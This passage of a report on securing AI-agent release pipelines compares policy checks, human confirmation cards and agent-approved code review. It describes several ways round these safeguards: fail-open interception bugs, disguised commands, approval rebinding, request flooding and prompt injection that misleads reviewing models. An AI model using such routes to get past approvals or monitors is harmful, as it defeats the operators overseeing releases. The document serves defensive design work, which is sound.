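| **Time:** releases happen on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00 | The check's own clock | A release at 3:00, when nobody is watching |
| **Size:** a release may change at most 20 files and no permissions file | The check's own comparison of the new files with the version now running | A replacement of the whole portal, or new permissions for it |
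| **Frequency:** D may make two releases an hour | A counter that the check keeps | A rapid series of false approvals |

Rules about time are not new either. Saltzer and Schroeder mention that a user might want to restrict access to weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00, a restriction that standard systems didn't provide.

R supplies none of the facts in the table. The check measures the size of the change directly, because a compromised R could describe a large change as a small one. It also has to count releases across all copies of D. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item asks two other agents to buy it. If each may buy one, they can buy two in total without either exceeding its limit. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking and reserving the remaining allowance in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of D could both find one release left in the hour and both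 use it.

Both the rules and the live system can change between approval and release. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that change infrastructure, therefore checks the state of the system and whether the policy version behind the approval is still in force. In the paper's example, an agent responding to an outage asks to open a remote-login port to the whole internet, and the check rejects the request.

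Even a correct policy can fail to limit what happens in the production system. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, the policy correctly permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail server accepts the credential and has no record of the limits. For D, the equivalent would be a policy that permits one version of the portal and a credential that permits any release. The tool may also do more than the request describes, for example if somebody updates the release tool so that it runs database scripts too. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping a list of each tool's possible effects for the policy check to use, and updating the list whenever the tool changes.

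### Covering every route to production

The rules protect production only if every release must pass them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends ensuring that no script or second agent can bypass an approval's conditions by reaching the same resource another way.

Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent may be able to call a tool by a route that avoids it. A check at the production server is much harder to avoid, but often the only information available there is whose credential was used. They recommend checks at several points. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the rules and keys on a separate machine, so that an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can't rewrite them.

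Several checks with the same rules can still behave differently. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested Shaw's own system, which could intercept a tool call in the agent's code, in front of the tool's server, on the network, or in a script that a coding agent runs before each call. All four points consulted the same decision service. They agreed in 1,865 comparisons, but 1,360 automatically generated test cases exposed one fault that the hand-written cases had missed. If a call contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more, the coding agent's script failed to process it and never consulted the service. The default setting let calls proceed when no decision arrived, so an agent could avoid the policy by including one very large number, even though the rules and the decision service were correct. A team can prevent this failure by making every point refuse a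 call when it receives no decision.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how well a rule-based check stops an agent that tries to evade it. The main test used 117 forbidden commands in disguise, for example with a file's location written in an unusual form. Without any check, 98.3% succeeded. A check on the text of each command reduced this to 43.6%, and a fuller set of checks to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a program can access, lowered it to 7.7%. The final set-up also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks, because the sandbox allowed programs to write in fewer places than the rules did.

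Disguise is a problem mainly when a check has to interpret free text. D's requests can instead use fixed fields for the service, environment and version, which leave less room for disguise. Writing the rules into D's prompt is a poor substitute for a separate check. Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they let through 90% to 100% of a sample of disguised commands. That figure assumes an agent that asks for confirmation will approve its own request.

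### Malicious code within the rules

The main objection to a policy check is that D exists to release new versions of the portal, so any workable policy has to permit this. If C contains a back door, changes six files and goes out on a Tuesday afternoon, it breaks none of the rules in the table. The check confirms that D may release the portal but doesn't examine what the new version does. That was R's job, and if R's approval is false, nobody has soundly judged the code.

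*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an example from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A policy check examined each transfer the agent requested. Under a permissive policy, contestants succeeded in 74.6% of attempts, and the check allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. Under the strictest policy, all 879 attempts failed.

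Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, presents this as evidence for strict policies. But the strictest policy gave the agent no permissions and a transfer limit of zero. A bank couldn't make payments under it, and D couldn't release anything under an equivalent policy. D's situation with the portal is closer to the permissive condition, where the attacker wants something that the policy allows. Uchibeke also states that the system evaluates actions, not content, and doesn't prevent harm from actions within an agent's permissions. The same limit applies to *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, in which a policy check stopped a compromised validator that held the signing key, because the policy forbade the blocked actions.

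A policy check still stops an attacker who controls R from reaching the billing system, releasing at night or changing forty services in an hour. But to deal with a back door in the portal, the team also needs evidence about the code that doesn't come from R.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes how a release could require such evidence. The agent declares what it wants to release, and a central service, the hub, gives the request a random identifier. The agent then collects signed statements from a test server, a code review system and a security scanner. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time. The hub authorises the release only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved, no review comments are unresolved and the scanner found no serious vulnerabilities.

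An attacker who controls the review system can sign only that system's statement, so they also need a change that passes the tests and the scan. Salfeld-Nebgen provides a working prototype but no measurements of how many malicious changes it would stop. The hub would also accept a false result from a compromised test server.

Public descriptions of agent systems rarely include this kind of separation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public agent set-ups and found clear descriptions of an independent validator in only 4, and of a way to recover or roll back after a bad action in only 2. Many others had partial descriptions, and some systems may have safeguards that are missing from their documentation.

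### Rebuilding from source

If D releases a package from a build server, the team can rebuild the same source on a second server that neither R nor the first server controls, then compare the digests of the two packages. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same package. Builds often include details such as the time or the machine's name, and the team has to remove these differences first.

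A mismatch is evidence that somebody tampered with the package after the source was final. The SolarWinds attackers inserted code during the build, so a rebuild on a clean platform would have produced a different package. But if the back door is in C's source, both servers build it into the package and the digests match. They also match if both servers download the same compromised component. Rebuilding therefore protects against a compromised build server, or against an R that can alter packages, but not against a contributor who deceived R about the source.

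### Tests and scans outside the reviewer's reach

The hub or policy check should get test results directly from a server whose settings, records and tests R can't change. Even then, tests detect only changes in behaviour that somebody thought to test for. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's data would probably catch a version of the portal that exposes those records, but the tests would miss a back door that gives extra rights to a single account name that none of them uses.

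Requiring tests to cover most of the code does little about this. Suppose the portal has 10,000 lines and the tests run 9,420 of them (94.2%). If a contributor adds a 40-line back door that no test runs, coverage falls to 93.8%, still far above Salfeld-Nebgen's 80%. A rule that tests must run every new line would be stricter, but a test can run a line without checking that the line does the right thing.

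Because the contributor can also edit the tests, the server should run the existing tests as well as the new ones, and the team should review the contribution more closely if it changes any existing test. Running the tests means running the contributor's code, so the machine that runs them should hold no production credentials, and the key for signing results should be on another machine.

Security scanners look for known vulnerabilities and suspicious patterns, such as an outdated component with a published flaw or a password left in the code. They can also help against a reused approval for an old version of the portal, because an up-to-date scan may find flaws discovered since R approved that version. A back door written for this portal won't be on any list of known vulnerabilities, so a scanner will miss it unless it resembles a pattern the scanner looks for.

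### Gradual release and rollback

The team can also limit the damage if malicious code gets through. In a gradual release, D sends the new version to a small share of the servers, perhaps 1%, while the rest keep the old one. A monitoring program compares the two and restores the old version if the new one does worse. Otherwise, D increases the share in steps.

This works well for faults that cause visible errors or delays, including accidental ones that R and the tests missed. It takes time because a small share of the servers handles few requests. If the portal receives 100 requests a second, 1% of the servers handle about 300 requests in five minutes. A fault that affects one request in a thousand then has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once.

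Malicious code may not cause any errors. A back door that waits for its author to log in looks healthy whether the rollout is at 1% or 100%. The team may be able to detect code that copies customer records by also monitoring which outside addresses the portal contacts and how much data it sends. The monitoring program should take these measurements from the network or the servers, because a malicious version of the portal could report false figures.

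The team can also stage the release, compare its actual outcome with the approved one and continue only if they match, as *Beyond Approved Actions* proposes. For C, this could reveal that the release had created a new administrator account, but not that it contained a back door that hadn't yet changed anything.

Starting with 1% of the servers doesn't necessarily limit the damage to 1% of customers. If every server can read the whole customer database, a malicious version on one server can copy all of it. Rollback removes the malicious code but can't retrieve the copied records. Restoring an old version of a payment service also doesn't return money the service has already sent. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that withdrawing an agent's permissions can't recall information that has already reached somebody.

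Rollbacks also have to follow the rules for releases, because restoring an old version is itself a release. If the monitoring program can restore any earlier version, an attacker might provoke a rollback to one with a known flaw. The team can prevent this by letting the program restore only the last version that ran normally and still passes the current security scan.

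## Fourth view: ask a person over a separate channel

On the fourth view, D should hold a risky release until a named person confirms it over a channel that no agent in the pipeline can read or write, which is called out-of-band confirmation. A release can satisfy every policy rule and still be one that nobody on the team wanted. A release manager can often tell, because they know whether anybody planned to update the portal today and whether there is a good reason to bring back version 7. A policy check may have nowhere to look up these facts.

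Many agents already ask a person before they act. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. They argue that most of these approvals protect less than they seem to. Under their proposed test, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who compromises the agent still can't produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

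The first part comes from login security, where a second factor is only useful if an attacker who gets the first can't also get the second. Suppose a bank asks for a password and a code from the customer's phone. If the customer types both into the same fake website, the attacker gets both, so they count as one factor against that attacker.

### The precedent in payment rules

The second part has a precedent in a 2018 EU regulation, which requires banks and other payment providers to link each confirmation code to one payment. The stated reason is that remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud (EUR-Lex, 2018). Under Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. A thief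 who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop therefore can't use it to send €4,000 to another account.

The same article covers batches of payments, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. It also requires providers to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees, because a code linked to the right payment is little help if the payer's screen shows a different one.

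For a release, the files correspond to the amount, and the service and environment correspond to the payee. The digests and one-time numbers from the second view can link the approval to those files, that service and that environment.

### Why the channel has to bypass the agent

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) studies when a service can be sure that a person approved an action. The model has a person, a service that carries out actions, and a platform, such as the person's computer, that an agent may have taken over. The paper proves that if the person can reach the service only through the platform, no protocol can both accept honest approvals and reject everything the person did not approve. The agent can alter what the person reads and what the service receives, so it could, for example, attach a password that the person typed for one action to a different action.

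The person therefore needs something outside the agent's control, usually a separate device. The device alone isn't enough. Among other things, it has to prove to the service that it generated its own key, or the service might accept a key made by the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues find that authenticator apps and hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys) generally don't meet the requirements as people normally use them. Their prototype, Countersign, meets them with an app for a phone or a Ledger hardware wallet, and the person approves with a button press or a biometric check. They assume that an agent can't physically press the button.

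The paper also defines a stronger guarantee that holds even if the person tries to delegate approval to an agent. A team might want this if its release manager is tired of prompts and would let an assistant answer them.

Existing procedures may fall short of both guarantees. In Anthropic's deployment guide, for example, a release manager authorises production releases through a change ticket. The ticket is a separate channel only if no agent in the pipeline can write to the ticket system in the manager's name.

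### Three ways to ask

Kodathala and colleagues compare three designs. The table applies them to a release.

| Design | Who writes what the person reads | How the person answers | What a compromised agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat reply** | The agent | By typing "yes" in the agent's own chat | Misdescribe the release, or supply the "yes" itself |
| **Narrated prompt** | The agent | On their phone | Describe one release and request another |
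| **Trusted card** | Trusted software, from the actual request | On their phone, with a passkey that signs the request | Ask repeatedly, or request a harmful release that looks ordinary |

A chat reply fails the first part of the test because the agent can write to the channel where the answer arrives. The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* exercise made a similar mistake when they asked a Discord account to confirm its own identity.

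With a narrated prompt, the agent can't click the button on the phone but still controls what the person thinks the button does. In a release pipeline, if D copies R's summary into the prompt, an attacker who controls R writes what the release manager reads, so the manager's confirmation is not independent of R.

One-time codes from an authenticator app have a similar weakness. The code doesn't identify an action, so if the manager types it into the agent's chat, the agent can use it for any request.

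### How a trusted card would work for change C

Kodathala and colleagues built a trusted-card system called Agent Step-Up. Its central part is a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the credentials and carries out actions for the agent. For change C it would work like this:

1. D asks the gateway to release C to the portal. It can attach an explanation, such as R's summary of the review.
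2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form that lists the tool, every argument, every target, the requesting agent and an expiry time. It then computes a digest of this record.
3. The gateway consults its policy, which requires a person's approval for production. It stores the record and gives D only a reference number.
4. The release manager opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. The page shows a card built from the stored record. D's explanation is in a closed box marked as untrusted.
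5. The manager approves. The phone checks who is holding it, for example with a fingerprint, and its passkey signs a value that includes the digest.
6. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt, which anyone with the manager's public key can check later.
7. D repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the record it stored in step 3. If D sends different details this time, nothing runs.

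D never receives the card or the value the phone signs, so a hijacked D can't alter either. The gateway itself takes a few milliseconds, and nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the manager.

The attacker may still choose some of the values on the card, so the gateway has to display them carefully. It makes invisible characters visible, lists every target in the title, and separates names chosen by the agent from the gateway's own labels. In one example, a request contained a command after 3,000 blank characters, which would have pushed it off the screen. The card replaced the blanks with a count and flagged the command.

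Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check that nothing runs under an approval unless the person approved that exact action or a limited set of similar ones. The proof needs three assumptions:

- the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation;
- only the person can register their first passkey;
- the page shows the same request that the phone is about to sign.

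Tamarin found an attack when any one of the assumptions was dropped. The last assumption is necessary because the phone signs the value without displaying what it stands for, so the manager has to trust the gateway's page.

### What agent software does by default

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, which are software for building and running agents. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes offer more than one way to ask for approval, and one offers none. The researchers could measure binding (whether the approved action is the one that runs) for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

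| Result | Mechanism | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK | It rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed |
| Passed | AutoGen's code approval | It runs exactly the code that the person approved |
| Passed | Model Context Protocol | The server keeps the arguments, so the client can't change them |
| Partial | Google ADK | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can edit its stored sessions can change the action |
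| Failed | LangGraph and Agno | They run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Failed | Pydantic AI | It runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| Failed | CrewAI's pre-call check | A later piece of code can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

The weakness in Agno was already publicly known to affect versions up to 3.0.9. The researchers repeated the test on 3.1.3, the latest release they could get, and could still change the action after approval.

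Other protections were also rare. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited how many requests an agent could have waiting. In five runtimes, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. In five runtimes, restoring a run to an earlier saved state let the same approval take effect twice, so D could release twice on one confirmation. By the researchers' reading, no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

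Good binding also doesn't guarantee that the person sees what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol passed the binding test, but its standard form for questions shows the person whatever text the server wrote. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments went through after the person's side accepted. The protocol's specification already advises developers to handle sensitive requests another way.

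These results describe the default features, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. But a team that adds D's approval step using an unmodified framework may get a pause that an attacker can bypass.

### How much the trusted card helps

Every "approver" in these experiments was a language model or a simple program that imitated a person, with an error rate that the researchers assumed. The results can show which designs give an approver the information needed to catch an attack, but not how often a release manager would use that information.

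The largest simulation used 609 pairs of ordinary tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read hostile text. In each pair, the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either a narrated prompt or a one-time code, and 3% of the time with a trusted card. The attacks in that 3% used actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone.

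The simulated approver in that comparison checked the whole display against the user's task, more carefully than any person would. The researchers also tried an approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it could see it. The trusted card made no difference for this approver, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5%. A team that doesn't know how its release managers read prompts can therefore leave R's summary off the card.

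The 15 language models caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest caught 90%. The models were less sensitive to the explanation, and removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Detection with the card was lowest, at 88%, when the attacker substituted a plausible value in plain view, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

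The models refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw only the description. Excluding refusals that cited placeholder text, the 16% falls to about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the gain in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned placeholders counted as a miss. But an approver who sees more detail has more to object to, so a release card full of unfamiliar file names could hold up sound releases.

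*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in a web browser operated by a language model. The software reads the pending action from the page's underlying structure and displays it on a card in the browser's own frame, which web pages can't alter. It checks the action again just before carrying it out. In 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The browser completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. Both studies found the card valuable, but both used simulated confirmers, so neither shows how well it would work with real people.

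### Repeated requests

An attacker who controls an agent can keep asking until the person makes a mistake. Suppose a release manager wrongly approves one malicious request in ten. If the attacker can make 30 requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the gateway locks the agent out after three refusals, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Agent Step-Up has this lockout. It also allows one waiting request per session and six calls a minute. In the simulations, the limits cut the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still a serious weakness. D may need far fewer requests than the simulated assistants, perhaps a few a day. A team could alert its security staff at the first refusal. A lockout also stops D's legitimate releases until somebody lifts it.

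Asking for approval less often may reduce fatigue. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions in which each prompt made the person check the next one less carefully. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these figures support selective prompts only if real people tire about as quickly as the simulation assumed.

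Agent Step-Up reduces prompts with an "allow similar" button, which lets the person pre-approve later requests that match on every detail except a few fields, which can vary within set limits. With a simulated approver who often clicked without reading, the button raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later requests. A release manager who pre-approved updates to the portal would run the same risk, since each update contains different code.

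### What the second device adds

In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, the phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own machine. The two gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons in the other scenarios. The remaining three differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar".

The experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from a separate channel, because they compromised the agent but never the machine's display. A card on that machine was therefore as reliable as one on a phone. Irshad and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the browser's frame or the operating system. Breckenridge and colleagues instead assume that the agent has taken over the whole machine, and they prove that in that case something outside the machine is necessary.

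Whether a team needs the phone therefore depends on what it thinks an attacker could do. If D can run commands on the machine that displays the card, a hijacked D might alter the card or click the button. The phone also produces a signature that an auditor can check later. If the card appears on a well-protected machine that D can't reach, such as the release manager's own computer, the phone may add little.

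### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The approvers were people, not AI agents, and the case shows how confirmation over a separate channel can fail when the display shows false information.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from three people. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, a company that makes wallet software, and signed with keys on hardware devices. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives signed what looked like a routine transfer between accounts, according to a New York Times interview reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). The chief financial officer called Zhou half an hour later to say that the money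 was gone.

Both companies gave the same cause for the attack. Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers compromised a Safe developer's credentials and deceived the signers into approving a malicious transaction. It added that outside experts found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet team attributed a "disguised malicious transaction" to a developer's compromised machine.

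*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the altered code on Safe's page. The page worked normally except when one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from this wallet. The code then replaced the transaction just before the signature and restored the original details on the page afterwards. The signers saw a transfer but signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

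The hardware devices gave the signers one more chance to notice the false transaction. Zhou said in a livestream that he had not checked the transaction on his device before signing, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers approved it without verifying the full details on their devices. But Rivas and colleagues doubt that a quick look would have revealed the problem. Much of the data was unreadable to a person, the false transaction differed only slightly from the real one, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January.

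If the test that Kodathala and colleagues propose is taken literally, these approvals passed both parts. The attackers couldn't sign for the executives, and the signatures covered exactly the transaction that ran. But the executives didn't know what they were signing. Kodathala and colleagues treat an accurate display of the transaction as a separate requirement, and the theft suggests that it deserves equal weight. The theft also shows that extra approvers add little if they share a source of information, since all three executives relied on the same page.

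A trusted card could fail in the same way. An attacker who controlled the gateway's page could show the release manager change C while the phone signed an approval for a different change. Moving the display from the agents to the gateway protects against a compromised R or D, but the team must then protect the gateway at least as well as production. A device that displays the request in readable form on its own screen would make the team less dependent on the gateway. Rivas and colleagues recommend such devices for cryptocurrency, and add that an internal service checking transactions against preset rules might have stopped the theft. For instance, a rule that this wallet could send money only to Bybit's other wallets would have applied regardless of what anyone's screen showed.

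### What a release manager can judge from a card

A card for C that showed only a digest would repeat Bybit's problem of unreadable data. The gateway should show facts about the request that the manager can compare with what they know, such as the service and environment, the current and proposed versions, the number of changed files, and any change to permissions. It should compute these facts itself or fetch them from systems that R and D can't alter.

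Such a card gives the manager a good chance of stopping several kinds of false approval. If an attacker reuses the March approval in June, the card shows version 7 replacing a newer version. If somebody presents a staging approval for production, the card shows production. If somebody forges an approval for a release that nobody planned, the manager may be the only one in the process who knows the release was unplanned.

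The card gives much less protection when a deceived or compromised R approves a back door in a planned release. The manager is expecting version 8 of the portal, and the card correctly shows version 8, six changed files and no new permissions. Kodathala and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the card describes accurately. To catch the back door, the manager would have to read and understand the six files, which is a second code review and takes far longer than answering a prompt on a phone.

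## Fifth view: let agents approve and make their review stronger

Supporters of the fifth view would have agents, not a release manager, read C's six files for back doors. They argue that people can't review code as fast as agents now write it, so a team should let R's approval count in full for most changes and focus on making R harder to fool.

### Why supporters want agents to approve

Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. The company's engineers ship an average of eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

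Much of the code that agents write has no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public repositories. Of these, 84% have either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person reviewed is probably lower.

Human approval can also be cursory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one of each person's requests for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects,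 and answering a prompt takes less thought than reviewing a pull request, so this is better evidence about frequent prompts than about code review.

People may take more care when they do review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could also mean the code had more problems.

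*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can already serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost than people. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and all the tests, and it works equally carefully at any hour. Monperrus thinks the common compromise, in which agents write code and people must approve it, is a dead end. The review queue grows as agents write faster, and overloaded reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass.

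Under Monperrus's proposal, an agent's approval would be enough for most bug fixes, updates and small features. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also step in when an agent was unsure.

Monperrus draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software. That is a different task from noticing a problem that a contributor has hidden. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, but a model's output can vary between runs on the same text.

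### Monperrus's answers to objections

One objection is that an agent may miss a defect and approve the change without doubt. Monperrus would require several independent agents, perhaps running different models, to agree before a change goes in. Developers should also train reviewers to admit when they don't know. Another objection is that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, so Monperrus would have a model specialised in security approve that part of the review.

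Critics also doubt that agents can judge long-term design or ethical consequences. Monperrus replies that reviewing individual changes was never a good way to handle either. Design documents work better for design questions, and careful requirements and monitoring after release work better for ethical ones.

Monperrus has no comparable answer to prompt injection, and advises treating it as a major threat. The paper concedes that no defence fully solves it and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. This objection matters most for D, because an attacker can exploit the weakness just by opening a pull request.

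### Companies that let agents approve

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote all of the code for an internal product, about a million lines. People may review the product's pull requests but don't have to. After writing a change, an agent asks other agents to review it, revises it until they are all satisfied, and often merges it itself.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents approve more than 19% of the software company's pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check safety, logic and whether the code matches its description, and the system won't approve large changes. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes written by Claude reached production on an agent's approval. This resembles the arrangement of C, R and D, although Intercom expects an engineer to watch each release and be ready to undo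 it.

Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that agents approve more than 60% of pull requests at Customer.io, a messaging company. The system rates each change by how much of the software it affects, then raises the rating if the change touches something sensitive, such as login code. It considers tests and other safeguards only after that, so good tests can't make a large change count as a small one. Changes to architecture and infrastructure go to people.

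*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar division at Anthropic. Claude alone reviews changes to the outer layers of the product, while a named person approves every change to its core. The team took more than six months to reach this point. It stopped requiring human review for particular files once Claude was catching all the problems there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a test set for future versions of the reviewer.

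The companies report few failures. Intercom undid none of the changes in a pilot of just over 100, and Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 approvals by agents. But if one approval in 200 caused an incident, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500. The agents also approve the easier changes. None of the companies reports how its reviewers perform against a contributor who is trying to deceive them, so good results on colleagues' changes are weak evidence about attacks.

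### How automatic approval modes work

Coding agents now use a similar arrangement for individual actions, with a second model approving risky commands in place of the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. OpenAI's version for Codex is called Auto-review. The table compares the two, using Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

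| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox and existing rules already allow |
| Goes to the reviewing model | Most other commands, web requests, outside tools, new subordinate agents and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders |
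| What the reviewing model sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the output of its tools | The request, the user's messages, and the agent's visible messages, actions and tool output |
| What it is meant to block | Destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and unauthorised production releases | Leaking secrets, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage |
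| After repeated refusals | Three in a row or twenty in a session return decisions to the user | Three in a row or ten of the last fifty stop the agent's current turn |
| Still goes to a person | Actions that the user's rules say to ask about | Permission to operate other applications on the user's computer |

The reviewing models interrupt people far less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and asked the user three times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model does not guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving some commands.

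These models judge whether an action fits the user's request and how much harm it could do. They aren't designed to find a back door in new code, and in auto mode ordinary edits to a project never reach the reviewing model. They are therefore more like the third view's policy check than like R, except that a model makes the decision.

If D ran in auto mode, the default rules would block a production release that the user hadn't authorised. But a subordinate agent gets its instructions from a coordinating agent, and the reviewing model receives them as user messages, so every task looks authorised, even a release the user never approved. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the coordinating agent hands it over.

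A reviewing model can also misjudge what someone has agreed to. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its model had allowed and found that the model had usually recognised the danger, but had treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a drastic step the user hadn't mentioned. A model that decides whether R's approval covers a release could make the same mistake. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

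### When an agent's approval counts on GitHub

Since September 2026, GitHub has let its AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this is off by default. Administrators can turn it on and choose which files Copilot may approve. If somebody adds commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

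A few days before, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The same product can therefore write a change and review it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) finds that Codex, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q also appear as both authors and reviewers in public GitHub data.

Teams can still reserve some decisions for people. According to GitHub, a person who assigns a task to Copilot can't give the required approval for the result. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that lets a team require approval from a particular group for particular files, such as two approvals from the security team for login code. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* proposes requiring two human approvals instead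 of one when an AI account has written any of the code.

GitHub counts a conditional approval as a full one. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies this and other problems at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. An engineer there approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but both changes went in without the fix.

### Making one reviewer harder to fool

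Hiding the author's description from R protects against some approvals obtained by deception, because a false claim or a trusted developer's name can't mislead R if R never sees it. In auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model so that the agent can't talk the model into approving an action. It also hides tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. In Anthropic's tests, the model caught fewer overreaching actions when its input included this material.

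But R still has to read C's code, and a contributor can put the same false claim in a code comment. Without the description, R also can't tell whether the change does what its author intended. A team could have a separate agent check this, as Intercom does, and keep the description from the agents that look for security problems.

Taking away R's credentials would stop an attacker who took over R from altering code or reaching production directly, though the attacker could still approve changes. Taking away its tools would also give attackers fewer ways to compromise it. The flaw at CodeRabbit, for example, was in a tool that processed contributors' files. But OpenAI found that its reviewer caught more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. A team could run those tools on a temporary machine with no secrets or network access, and keep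 R's signing key elsewhere.

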